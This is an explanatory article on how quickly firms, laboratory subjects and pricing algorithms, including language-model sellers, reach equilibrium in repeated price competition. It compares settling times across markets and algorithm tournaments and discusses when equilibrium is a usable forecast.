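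Learning can still reach equilibrium in the running example, because sellers can remove dominated prices one by one, as reasoning players would. With whole-number prices from 25 to 100, a seller who usually charges 99 and occasionally 25 earns more than one who charges 100, whatever the rival does. Similar mixes then rule out 99, 98 and so on until only 25 is left. Mean-based algorithms eliminate the same prices without this reasoning. They stop charging 100 because its average profit is lower than another price's, and 99 then becomes worse for the same reason. The paper's theorem guarantees that they reach 25 but doesn't give the speed.

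This guarantee depends on the lowest available price being above cost. If the sellers can also charge 20, A earns nothing at any price from 20 up against a rival who always charges 20. No mix of prices then beats 100 in every case, so the removal never starts. The sellers may still reach a competitive price, but this argument no longer proves that they will.

Electricity markets can fall outside the classes of games in which learning settles at an equilibrium. If neither seller can supply everyone and the auction pays each seller its own bid, the sellers have to randomise their bids in equilibrium. Cason and colleagues report that in earlier laboratory markets with randomised equilibria, the average frequencies of prices came close to the equilibrium prediction, but prices kept cycling.

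## How long people and firms have taken to reach equilibrium

People and firms that have to find an equilibrium by competing are often slow to reach it. They are a fairer comparison for an algorithm that needs 100,000 rounds to reach an equilibrium price than a person who can work out the answer in a few lines. In one new market that economists followed from its first day, electricity companies took about three and a half years to reach equilibrium.

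### Six years of bidding in a new electricity market

Britain's grid operator, National Grid, has to keep the frequency of the electricity supply within one percent of 50 hertz. The frequency drops when demand exceeds supply, so National Grid takes control of some generating units and adjusts their output within seconds, a service called frequency response. Until November 2005, generating companies had to provide it at a fixed price of about £1.70 per megawatt hour. After that, they submitted a bid for each unit once a month, and National Grid paid them the bid price for the units it used.

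In *Just starting out*, Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017) followed this market for its first 72 months. Demand and the set of sellers stayed fairly stable for the first three and a half years, so changes in bids during that time probably came from learning. The firms had provided the service for years, and Doraszelski and colleagues assume that they knew their own costs. They did not know how their rivals would bid or how strongly National Grid would react to prices, but they could learn both from everyone's bids and quantities, which National Grid regularly published.

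| Period | Average price per megawatt hour | How bids changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | Rose from £3.10 to £7.20 | Each month, 4 in 10 units changed their bids, by £1 to £3 |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | Fell to £4.80 | 3 in 10 units, by about £1 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | Stayed between £4.30 and £5.10 | 3 in 10 units, by about £0.50 |

In the first period, some firms experimented, some followed a leader, and some left their bids unchanged for months. Ian Foy, head of energy management at Drax, the largest seller, recalled that "to some extent it was guess work". Drax hired a trader for this market in 2006 and more than tripled its revenue there within a year. Prices began to fall when two rivals, Barking and Seabank, cut their bids sharply and took business from Drax. In late 2007 Drax raised its bid for exactly two months, then lowered it when no other firm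 raised its own.

To judge whether the final prices fit an equilibrium, Doraszelski and colleagues needed the firms' costs, which they could not observe. They worked them out in steps:

- They estimated how National Grid responded to prices. A unit that raised its bid by 1 percent lost about 1.6 percent of its share.
- They assumed that in the last period firms' bids were not systematically too high or too low, and calculated the costs that would make this true.
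- They checked whether those costs were plausible. The average was £1.40, a little below the old fixed price, which probably included some profit.
- They looked for signs of collusion. Rival firms' bids did not tend to move together, and the cartel arrangements they tried would have implied negative costs.

The equilibrium price was therefore more than three times marginal cost. National Grid did not treat the units as interchangeable, because some were more precise or better placed than others. A firm could charge more than its rivals without losing all its business, so competition would not drive prices down to marginal cost.

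The second step assumes part of what it is meant to test. If the firms had all settled on mistaken bids, the method would have produced wrong costs and still shown a good fit. The plausible costs, the lack of visible collusion, and the firms' response to later changes are better evidence of equilibrium. From mid-2009, fuel prices rose, more stations became active, and National Grid nearly doubled the amount of frequency response it bought through separate long-term contracts. Bids moved only a little and stayed near the calculated equilibrium.

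Doraszelski and colleagues then compared equilibrium with several learning models. In these models, each firm uses fictitious play to predict its rivals' bids, and some versions give recent months more weight. Each firm also re-estimates every month how sensitive National Grid is to price. The table gives the average error in predicting the monthly price.

| Model | March 2007 to May 2009 | June 2009 to October 2011 |
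|---|---|---|
| Firms respond to rivals' latest bids and learn about demand | £0.28 | £0.15 |
| Firms weight all of their rivals' past bids equally and learn about demand | £0.44 | £0.24 |
| Nash equilibrium, with demand known | £0.53 | £0.17 |

While prices were still falling, the best learning models had about half the error of the equilibrium model. The equilibrium model's predicted prices change only when costs or demand change, so they dropped almost at once to the level actual prices took two years to reach. The learning models' advantage shrank month by month, and from the end of the second period the two kinds of model were almost equally accurate.

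The learning model also predicted prices well without monthly corrections. It started from the bids of early 2007, used only its own predictions of later bids, and missed the price by an average of £0.31 over the next 27 months. This was not a true forecast, though, because the cost estimates came from bids made after those 27 months.

The slow adjustment may have cost the firms little. Most bids were 15 to 20 percent away from the best bid in hindsight, but Pakes (2018), in *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, puts the average loss of profit at only 3.5 percent. One large firm, RWE, rarely changed its bids and lost about £768,000 over six years. Doraszelski and colleagues doubt that this loss would have justified hiring someone full-time to improve the bids. Sellers in Bertrand's game also have little to gain from changing their prices when they are near equilibrium.

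This is a single market, and none of the models explains its first 16 months, when firms were experimenting. Still, it is strong evidence that competent, well-informed firms with real money at stake can take years to reach equilibrium.

### Insurers learning about their customers

*Firm Learning in a Selection Market* (Lucarelli and Saltzman, 2024) studies California's health insurance exchange, which opened in 2014 under the Affordable Care Act. Insurers set each year's premiums months in advance, so their latest complete data are from two years before. The 2016 premiums were the first that insurers could base on a full year of experience in the exchange.

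Lucarelli and Saltzman estimated what insurers would have charged if they had known their customers' preferences and medical costs from the start. Average premiums would have been 6.9 percent higher than they were in 2016, 3.4 percent higher in 2017 and 0.1 percent higher in 2018. Insurers' cost forecasts also improved. In 2014, Kaiser overestimated its average monthly costs by $115 and Health Net underestimated its own by $118, but by 2018 such errors were much smaller.

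The gap therefore closed by the fifth set of premiums, which was the third that insurers could set using exchange data. But the fully informed premiums come from a model. The study also measures how quickly insurers learned about customers rather than about each other, whereas the electricity firms had to learn about both.

Doraszelski and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found the US market in sulphur dioxide emission permits reasonably efficient within four years. All three markets took roughly three to five years to settle, although the insurers set prices once a year and the generators once a month. Three cases can't establish a rule, and economists may be more likely to study markets that settle. But these cases do suggest that counting rounds alone can mislead when firms in different markets get different amounts of information and time to think in each round.

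### Two, three and four sellers in the laboratory

In *Price competition and market concentration*, Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) tested Bertrand's prediction under conditions that favoured it. Each student in a group bid a whole number from 2 to 100. The lowest bidder earned points equal to their bid, and the others earned nothing. Students who tied for the lowest bid split the points. The only equilibrium is for everyone to bid 2, whatever the size of the group.

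Each session lasted ten rounds. Twelve students formed new random groups every round, which made it hard to cooperate with a particular rival, and they saw everyone's bids after each round. Dufwenberg and Gneezy also ran the two-seller groups with 24 students, in case a larger pool changed their behavior. They held two sessions of each version.

| Sellers in each group | Average winning bid in round 1 | Average winning bid in round 10 |
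|---|---|---|
| 2, from 12 students | 29.7 and 23 | 37.8 and 36 |
| 2, from 24 students | 10.4 and 7.4 | 20.5 and 24.3 |
| 3 | 21.5 and 16.5 | 5.3 and 3.2 |
| 4 | 24 and 6.3 | 2 and 2.4 |

By round 10, the winning bid had reached or nearly reached equilibrium with four sellers, but with two it was further from equilibrium than at the start. Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest that a seller's small doubts about rivals matter more when there are few rivals. For example, a seller might think that each rival has a 5 percent chance of carelessly bidding 100 and will otherwise bid 2.

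- Against one rival, a bid of 99 earns 4.95 points on average and a bid of 2 earns 1.05.
- Against two rivals, a bid of 99 wins only if both are careless. It earns about 0.25, and a bid of 2 earns about 0.70.

This accounts for the difference between two sellers and three, though it is an illustration and not a model fitted to the bids.

In the electricity-auction experiment, by contrast, extra sellers made convergence rarer. The difference may come partly from how convergence was measured. In the laboratory, the winning bids converged but many losing bids did not. With four sellers, the average of all bids in round 10 was 13.9 in one session and 20.5 in the other. Graf and colleagues judged convergence by every agent's offers, and by that standard these sessions would probably have counted as failures to converge too.

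Dufwenberg and Gneezy ran only ten rounds and left open what two sellers would do with more. In one two-seller session, a student bid 2 in every round, but this did not bring the others' bids down.

### The same equilibrium learned at different speeds

Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, varied how hard an equilibrium was to learn without changing the equilibrium. In their game, a producer's output harms a neighbour. The producer names the compensation the neighbour will receive per unit, and the neighbour names the tax the producer will pay per unit. Both numbers lie between 0 and 40. The producer then chooses how much to make. Each player also pays a penalty that grows with the gap between the two numbers.

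In equilibrium both players name 16, whatever the size of the penalties. But the neighbour's penalty changes its best response when the producer names something else. If the producer names 20:

- With no penalty, the neighbour's best response is 14, on the other side of the equilibrium. Players who respond to each other then overshoot back and forth.
- With a penalty setting of 20, the best response is 16, whatever the producer names.
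- With a setting of 40, the best response is 17, so the players approach 16 from the same side.

At settings of 20 or more, the game is supermodular, so common learning rules are sure to converge. In an idealised continuous-time model of best responses, play converges at every setting, including zero. That guarantee doesn't show how quickly people will learn.

Chen and Gazzale ran 27 sessions at the University of Michigan, each with 12 students, 60 rounds and a new random partner every round. The table shows how often players named 15, 16 or 17 in the last 20 rounds, when the producer's own penalty setting was 20, and the share that Chen and Gazzale's simulations predict for round 500.

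| Neighbour's penalty setting | Producers, rounds 41–60 | Neighbours, rounds 41–60 | Producers, round 500 (simulated) | Neighbours, round 500 (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 52% | 57% |
| 18 | 46% | 61% | 71% | 87% |
| 20 | 48% | 58% | 66% | 83% |
| 40 | 44% | 65% | 70% | 93% |

Neighbours were about twice as likely to be near equilibrium when the setting was 18 or more. Reaching the theoretical threshold of 20 made no visible difference, so people may learn a game that narrowly fails the condition for guaranteed convergence just as well as one that meets it. Even in the easier versions, at most about a third of players in either role named exactly 16 in the last 20 rounds. They had little reason to be exact, since with both settings at 20, being one unit off cost the producer half a cent and the neighbour 1.4 cents.

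The round-500 figures depend on a learning model that Chen and Gazzale fitted to two sessions of each version and then tested on the remaining sessions. The model predicted average play well, but it predicted individual choices only slightly better than random guessing. The test covered the same 60 rounds, so it shows that the model describes other students but not that it describes later rounds. Simulated players needed about 90 rounds to get as close to equilibrium as real players did in 60. Chen and Gazzale also fitted the model four times for each version and kept the fit that gave the most convergence. The ranking of the versions is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

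### Cooperation that unravels slowly

When two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, both defect in every round in equilibrium. Defecting is best in the last round whatever happened before. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so defecting is best there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students at New York University play 20 or 30 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a newly drawn partner. The games lasted four or eight rounds, and the payoffs made cooperation either fairly safe or risky. If the safer version's payoffs are scaled so that each player earns 1 a round when both cooperate and 0 when both defect, a player who defects alone earns 2 and one who cooperates alone loses 1.42.

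In the safer eight-round games, first-round cooperation rose with experience to nearly 90 percent, the opposite of what backward induction predicts. But the collapse of cooperation toward the end of the games slowly moved to earlier rounds. Cooperation lasted about six rounds in the first few games and only four or five in the last few.

Embrey and colleagues explain this with threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of 6 cooperates for five rounds as long as the partner does, then defects from round 6 on. At first, many students switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As they learned to use thresholds, they stopped defecting early in the game, so first-round cooperation rose. Meanwhile, the thresholds moved to earlier rounds.

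These opposing changes also explain why earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether experience makes people defect sooner. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five of them, with 340 participants. Average cooperation rose with experience in games longer than eight rounds and fell in shorter ones. But once players had settled on threshold strategies, the first defection moved earlier in every dataset.

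Thresholds fall slowly because players gain by defecting one round before their partner but not much sooner. Suppose that, in the safer eight-round game, three-quarters of partners defect from round 8 and the rest from round 6. Defecting from round 7 earns about 6.9 points on average, defecting from round 6 earns 6.5, and defecting from round 5 earns 6, so a player who has been defecting from round 6 would do better to wait until round 7. Cooperation therefore unravels only as fast as the more cooperative players lower their thresholds.

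Thirty games were too few to show where the decline in cooperation would end, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games. Cooperation kept falling in the simulations, but where the payoffs favoured it, a noticeable amount could remain even after long experience. The speed of the decline varied because of the payoffs rather than differences in how the students learned.

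Supporters of equilibrium can point out that experience eventually moved thresholds in the predicted direction in every version, and for the predicted reason. Each player gains by defecting just before the partner, and backward induction repeats this step. Someone who knew only the theory would have correctly expected cooperation to break down from the end of the game.

In the same data, the equilibrium looks useless as a forecast. It predicts defection in round one, but after as many as 240 rounds, nearly nine in ten students still opened by cooperating. Few people outside a laboratory play the same eight-round game with 30 partners. A better way to forecast is to calculate how likely a partner must be to cooperate before cooperating is worth the risk. In a simplified version of the game, where each partner either always defects or cooperates until someone defects, that probability is about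 0.19 in the safer eight-round game and about 0.85 in the risky four-round game. It is about 0.4 in the other two versions, where students began by cooperating about equally often.

The second reading is better for predicting behaviour over a few dozen games. The equilibrium indicates which way thresholds move, but a prediction of first-round defection would have been badly wrong in these games. One could still defend the equilibrium prediction by arguing that the students were playing a slightly different game. In 1982, the economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed that doubts about whether a partner is fully rational and selfish can make cooperation an equilibrium for many rounds. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, but the continuing fall in thresholds suggests that the students had not yet settled at any equilibrium.

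### What a short record can show

A short experiment can show which way play is moving, where it pauses and roughly how many rounds the early changes take, but even the direction can mislead. Over the first six rounds of one of Dufwenberg and Gneezy's two-seller sessions, the average winning bid fell steadily from 29.7 to 16. In one of the four-seller sessions, it rose from 6.3 to 28. Anyone extending these trends would have expected the two-seller groups to reach equilibrium and the four-seller groups to move away from it. By round 10, the average winning bid was 37.8 in the two-seller session and 2.4 in the four-seller session.

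Prices in the British electricity market also reversed direction after rising for 16 months. In the safer eight-round prisoner's dilemma, overall cooperation first rose and then fell, so an experimenter who stopped early would have reported that experience makes people more cooperative. The causes of these reversals, such as players learning to use thresholds, became clear only with more rounds and more detailed data.

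Extrapolating from a period of stable play is no safer than extrapolating from a trend. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar simulated populations in which play seemed to settle with some cooperation for a long time before cooperation eventually died out. Nachbar calls this apparent settling "pseudo" convergence.

A learning model fitted to observed rounds can forecast later ones, but the forecast depends on people continuing to learn in the same way. The best test is to fit the model to early rounds and check it against later ones. Chen and Gazzale instead tested on other sessions, and Doraszelski and colleagues' 27-month prediction is only partly a test of this kind.

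With those limits, the studies give a rough idea of human speeds.

| Who was learning | How long they took |
|---|---|
| British electricity firms | About 42 monthly bids |
| Californian health insurers | About five yearly premiums |
| Four sellers in the laboratory | 8 to 10 rounds, for the winning bid |
| Three sellers in the laboratory | Close after 10 rounds |
| Two sellers in the laboratory | Not within 10 rounds |
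| Producer and neighbour, easier versions | Roughly half of choices near equilibrium after 60 rounds |
| Safer eight-round prisoner's dilemma | Not within 30 games |

People need far fewer rounds than the algorithms partly because they start with far more knowledge. The students knew the rules and payoffs, and the electricity firms could study every rival's past bids before bidding, but the learning agents in the electricity auctions started without that knowledge. The agents' slowest successful runs took about 2,400 times as many rounds as the British firms needed, though with hourly auctions they would take only about three times as long in total.

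## Judging a learning algorithm by its speed and its end point

A learning algorithm should be judged separately on where its prices end up and how long they take to get there, because neither predicts the other. Some algorithms reach the equilibrium price after millions of rounds, while others settle far above it.

### Seven learners in 28 markets

The tournament in *How language model agents reshape price competition* covered all 28 pairings of the seven algorithms below, with ten runs of ten million rounds for each pairing. Sellers chose among 21 prices, from 0.10, their cost, to a ceiling of 0.36. They were in equilibrium when both charged the same price and it was at most 0.126.

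| Algorithm | What it learns from | How it chooses a price |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | Its own profit | At random, favouring prices with high estimated profits |
| BM-RM | Its own profit | Combines 21 Exp3-style learners to reduce swap regret |
| UCB | Its own profit | Highest average profit, plus a bonus for rarely tried prices |
| PPO | Its own profit, with recent prices as context | Adjusts its pricing policy towards higher total profit |
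| FTRL | What every price would have earned | Favours the prices with the highest totals so far |
| Regret matching | What every price would have earned | Shifts towards prices it regrets not having charged |
| Weighted fictitious play | The rival's prices | Best response to a record that fades by a tenth each round |

The last three are full-information learners, which use the rival's price to work out what they would have earned at other prices.

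| Sellers in the market | Pairings | Time to settle | Pairings that ended at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full-information learners | 6 | Within 10,000 rounds | 6 |
| One full-information learner | 12 | Median of 50,000 rounds | 11 |
| No full-information learner | 10 | Median of 640,000 rounds | 8 |

Two copies of BM-RM ended at equilibrium, as the theorem about swap regret implies, but they took about four million rounds. PPO and weighted fictitious play ended at a price of 0.219, almost halfway from cost to the ceiling, even though weighted fictitious play is a full-information learner.

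That was the only failure among the 21 pairings without UCB. Five of the seven pairings with UCB ended at equilibrium, but UCB and PPO ended at 0.166, and two copies of UCB ended at 0.343, close to the ceiling. UCB's end point therefore depends on its rival, so giving it a single mark would be misleading.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* describes a likely cause, which Hansen, Misra and Pai identified in 2021. Copies of UCB can end up trying the same prices at the same times. If two copies always charge the same price, they split the market in every round, so each earns 130 at a price of 0.36 and only 13 at 0.126. Neither gets data on what undercutting would earn, so both estimate that the highest price is best. This pattern breaks when the rival uses a different algorithm.

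The paper's own experiments covered four algorithms and five markets, and only two copies of a UCB variant kept prices high. Their results varied a lot between runs, and the effect was much smaller with more than three sellers.

An algorithm can also settle quickly because of where it starts. Weighted fictitious play starts at marginal cost and keeps its price as long as no other price would earn more. Two copies therefore start at an equilibrium and stay there, so their speed doesn't show how quickly they would reach it from a price of 0.36.

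### Why learning from profits alone takes so long

A seller who learns only from its own profit sees the result of one price per round, but it could often work out how other prices would have done. If it sells all 1,000 units at 0.23, every lower price would have sold them too. If it sells nothing, every higher price would also have sold nothing, and if it sells half, the rival must have charged 0.23. Standard bandit algorithms ignore this information because they treat the 21 prices as unrelated. They learn nothing about the other 20 prices in each round, which is part of why they are slow.

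Protecting a seller against the worst possible rival also slows its learning against an ordinary one. In the tournament, Exp3 charged a random price in a share of rounds that shrank over the run, following a formula that limits its regret against any opponent. With 21 prices, that share is about 14 percent after 2,000 rounds, 6 percent after 10,000 and 0.8 percent after 640,000. Under the equivalent formula for BM-RM, the recommended share is almost 88 percent for a run of only 2,000 rounds.

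*Mean-based algorithms* proves that some of this delay is unavoidable for the algorithms it studies. If one price's average profit trails another's by more than a number γ, these algorithms are guaranteed to charge the worse price with a probability of at most γ. When sellers see only their own profits, γ can't shrink faster than about 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Extending the guarantee to gaps ten times smaller therefore takes at least about 100 times as many rounds.

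Gaps in pricing games shrink as prices approach equilibrium. In the tournament's market, undercutting a shared price of 0.36 by one step raises a seller's profit by 45 percent of the monopoly profit. Undercutting 0.139, the last price above the equilibrium range, raises it by only 2.5 percent of the monopoly profit. The second gap is 18 times smaller, so by this measure it takes about 320 times as many rounds to detect reliably. The bound is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how long a particular run will take, but it supports the earlier explanation of why the last stretch is slow.

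Experimenters sometimes give up a convergence guarantee to gain speed. The main experiments in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* use a version of Exp3 with a fixed exploration rate, because exploration fades too slowly in the version covered by the convergence theorem. The faster version also ended near equilibrium, but there was no proof that it would. A later mean-based version of Exp3, in *Mean-based algorithms*, converged faster than the earlier one in some of the same games. Slow convergence in one implementation is therefore weak evidence that the whole class is slow.

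### What slow learning costs a seller

Slow learners lose money even if they would eventually find the right price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* measured this by having four of the standard learners compete against sellers run by a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. In one version, here called the summary seller, the model reads a summary of what each price earned over the past 75 rounds and gives a probability for each price. The seller draws its prices from those probabilities for the next 25 rounds. The model never sees the rival's price.

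In ten runs of 2,000 rounds against each of Exp3, BM-RM, PPO and UCB, the summary seller earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit. On average it earned 27.7 more per round than its rival, a difference of about a tenth of what a monopolist would earn. In the last 200 rounds, the learners were still charging more than they needed to, and the summary seller undercut them 57 to 60 percent of the time.

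The summary seller has no guarantee of low regret. In simulations, a simple rule reproduced its behaviour well. The rule keeps most of the previous probabilities, favours recently profitable prices, avoids prices above the current range, and tests only a few steps upward. Against some sequences of rival prices, its regret would grow in proportion to time. But over 2,000 rounds, adjusting quickly earned more than using algorithms with much better long-run guarantees.

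These profit shares reflect more than slow learning. In the 2,000-round runs, Exp3 charged a random price in 30 percent of rounds and BM-RM in 50 percent, and neither rate fell over time. A rival that picks half its prices at random is easy to undercut however well it learns. The ten-million-round tournament used different settings, with exploration that faded over time, so the short runs can't be treated as its first 2,000 rounds. The experiment also used only one language model in one simple market, and the profits leave out the cost of the model's 80 queries per run.

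The same language model reached a very different end point when it received different information. A second version, the history seller, is instructed to maximise long-run profit and sets one price every round after reading the full record of the past 100 rounds, including the rival's prices. When two history sellers competed in five runs of 300 rounds, buyers kept only 15 percent of the available gains, which corresponds to an average price of about 0.32. Buyers kept 95 percent when two summary sellers competed, at an average price of about 0.113.

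The experimenters then changed the history seller one feature at a time, in a market with slightly different goods. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the excess over the equilibrium price, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. The five runs of each version varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the effects are a good reason to treat the end point as a measure of the whole set-up, including the information the model receives, and not of the language model alone.

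Full-information rivals were harder to exploit. One of them, coin betting, stayed a step or two below the history seller's high prices and took 71 percent of the combined profit over 300 rounds. Against regret matching, the history seller took 75 percent, but prices were so low that the two sellers together earned only 16 percent of the monopoly profit. Each result comes from a single run. The second also shows why reports of profit share should include total profit.

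### Testing an algorithm on a game with a known answer

Graf and colleagues' minimum test, whether a learner can find an equilibrium that is already known, is sensible. If a learner can't find the price of 20 in Bertrand's game, nobody should rely on its prices in a market where the equilibrium is unknown. But passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the experimenter can keep adjusting the learner until it passes.

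How much adjustment is acceptable depends on what the algorithm is for. An analyst who uses it only to compute an equilibrium can adjust it freely, because calculating the deviation gain will show whether the result is an equilibrium, however the algorithm found it. An analyst who wants to know whether real sellers would reach the equilibrium can't. If only one setting in a hundred reaches 20, the experiment shows that sellers could get there, but not that they probably would.

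*Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* shows how much the settings can matter. In the version where neither seller can supply everyone, Graf and colleagues tested 169 combinations of learning rates for the actor and critic networks, with ten runs of 15,000 rounds for each. Some combinations reached an equilibrium every time, and others hardly ever did. Most of the successes disappeared between actor learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0025.

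With so many combinations, luck alone can produce a good score. If each of the 169 truly succeeded half the time, about two on average would still succeed in at least nine of their ten runs, and there is an 84 percent chance that at least one would. Running the best combination again with new random numbers would test whether its score was luck.

Runs with a high actor rate and a low critic rate also counted as successes, but Graf and colleagues suspect that the agents had merely run into the edges of the price range. The lower bids, which can be anything up to 52 in equilibrium, sat at the bottom of that range. Catching this requires inspecting the paths as well as the success rate.

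Good settings for one game can also be poor settings for a very similar one. The largest memory badly delayed arrival in the game with an equilibrium price of 20, but in this version many runs with that memory settled after about 5,000 rounds. An analyst who tuned the memory on only one of these auctions would have learned little about the other.

Settings can also change how the simulated sellers behave along the way. Graf and colleagues compared ways of rescaling the numbers inside the networks. When sellers did not see the previous round's bids, they reached equilibrium in about 100 percent of runs with a method called layer normalisation, 99 percent with no rescaling and 77 percent with batch normalisation. But sellers with layer normalisation swapped the roles of high and low bidder less often than sellers with no rescaling. The method with the best success rate therefore also produced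 less competitive sellers, and Graf and colleagues conclude that choosing a method in effect means making an assumption about behaviour.

It is safer to choose settings by a rule that doesn't depend on the expected price, fix them, and then test them on games that weren't used to choose them. The exploration formula for Exp3 is such a rule because it depends only on the number of prices and rounds.

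The language-model experiment met it only partly. The experimenters chose the summary seller's settings, including the 25-round interval, by ranking candidates on four measures, one of which was NashConv. Because they selected partly for closeness to equilibrium, it is less surprising that two summary sellers ended there. They also fixed a second version, chosen mainly for high profits and prices after dropping the candidates with the worst scores on the four measures. That version also ended near equilibrium, which is better evidence because its selection favoured the opposite result.

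Even a fixed rule leaves some choices open, such as which part of each run to score. The experimenters ranked candidates on a mix of early and late stretches of each run. They reported that if they had used only the last fifth, the same rule would have picked a 50-round interval for the summary seller and reduced UCB's exploration setting from 1.7 to 0.025.

### Choosing a forecast for a limited time

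An equilibrium price is useful as a forecast only if sellers reach it well before the market changes. A new cost, a new rival or a shift in demand changes the equilibrium price, and sellers have to adjust again. Graf and colleagues call these adjustments "reequilibrations".

Experienced learners can be slower to adjust than beginners. Suppose one price earned a seller 1 per round for a year, then nothing after the market changed, while another price earned 0.5 throughout. A learner that compares averages over its whole history will prefer the first price for another year. *Mean-based algorithms* describes how an auctioneer can exploit a bidder that learns this way by attracting it with low prices and then raising them. The convergence theorem for these learners still holds when they start with experience from an earlier market, because the old records eventually stop mattering.

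Settling times measured from a fresh start may therefore underestimate how long a market takes to settle after a change. A careful experimenter would change the cost in the middle of a run and measure how long the market takes to settle again.

An analyst can decide whether to use equilibrium as a forecast by comparing the settling time with the time available. Suppose a regulator is forecasting the average price over the next year and expects costs and demand to stay fixed during that time. Sellers change their prices every ten minutes, the average reported for products on Amazon in 2018, so a year contains 52,560 rounds. The equilibrium price is 20, the price averages 35 while sellers are learning, and the regulator can accept an error of 1.

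If sellers settle after S rounds, the price averages 15 above equilibrium for the first S of the 52,560 rounds and equals the equilibrium price after that. The equilibrium forecast of the average price over all rounds is then too low by 15 × S/52,560. The table applies this formula to the tournament's settling times.

| Sellers | Settling time | Share of the year spent learning | Error of the equilibrium forecast | Decision |
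|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two full-information learners | Up to 10,000 rounds, or about ten weeks | Up to 19% | Up to 2.9 | Measure the settling time more precisely |
| One full-information learner | 50,000 rounds, or about 11 months | 95% | 14.3 | Forecast the path |
| No full-information learner | 640,000 rounds, or about 12 years | All of it | About 15 | Forecast the path |
| Two copies of UCB | Not within ten million rounds, or about 190 years | All of it | Depends on where prices settle | Don't use the equilibrium at all |

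An error of at most 1 requires sellers to settle within a fifteenth of the year, or about 3,500 rounds. The tournament measured settling in blocks of 10,000 rounds, so it can't show whether two full-information learners are that fast. If they needed only 500 rounds, the error would be about 0.14 and the equilibrium would be an excellent forecast. In an hourly auction, a year has only 8,760 rounds, so it's unclear whether the same learners would settle within it.

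The budget favors the equilibrium forecast in two ways. First, a real seller may sell nothing in ten minutes whatever it charges, so it could need many price changes to learn what a simulated seller learns in one round. Second, half of the runs take longer than the median settling time. If settling late would be harmful, the regulator should use the time by which nine runs in ten have settled. Ten runs are too few to estimate that time well, since the slowest of the ten exceeds it only about 65 percent of the time.

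When sellers have too little time to reach equilibrium, the analyst has to forecast the path of prices. This means starting simulated sellers at today's prices, fixing their settings in advance, running the simulation many times, and reporting the median and spread of prices at the dates that matter. In the British electricity market, learning models predicted the falling prices better than the equilibrium model did.

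In the 2,000-round runs between the summary seller and standard learners, buyers kept between 72 and 84 percent of the available gains, which corresponds to average prices between about 0.142 and 0.173. These prices were 13 to 37 percent above the highest equilibrium price, 0.126.

Some price paths don't settle, so they have no end point to forecast. In one run with three history sellers, the price repeatedly fell towards the equilibrium range and jumped back up. It was between 0.11 and 0.35 in the middle 80 percent of rounds, so an average would hide most of what buyers experienced. In another run, four of the same sellers all charged the ceiling price from round 74 on. These were single runs, so they don't show whether the number of sellers or chance made the difference. A useful forecast of the price path would need enough repeated runs to tell.
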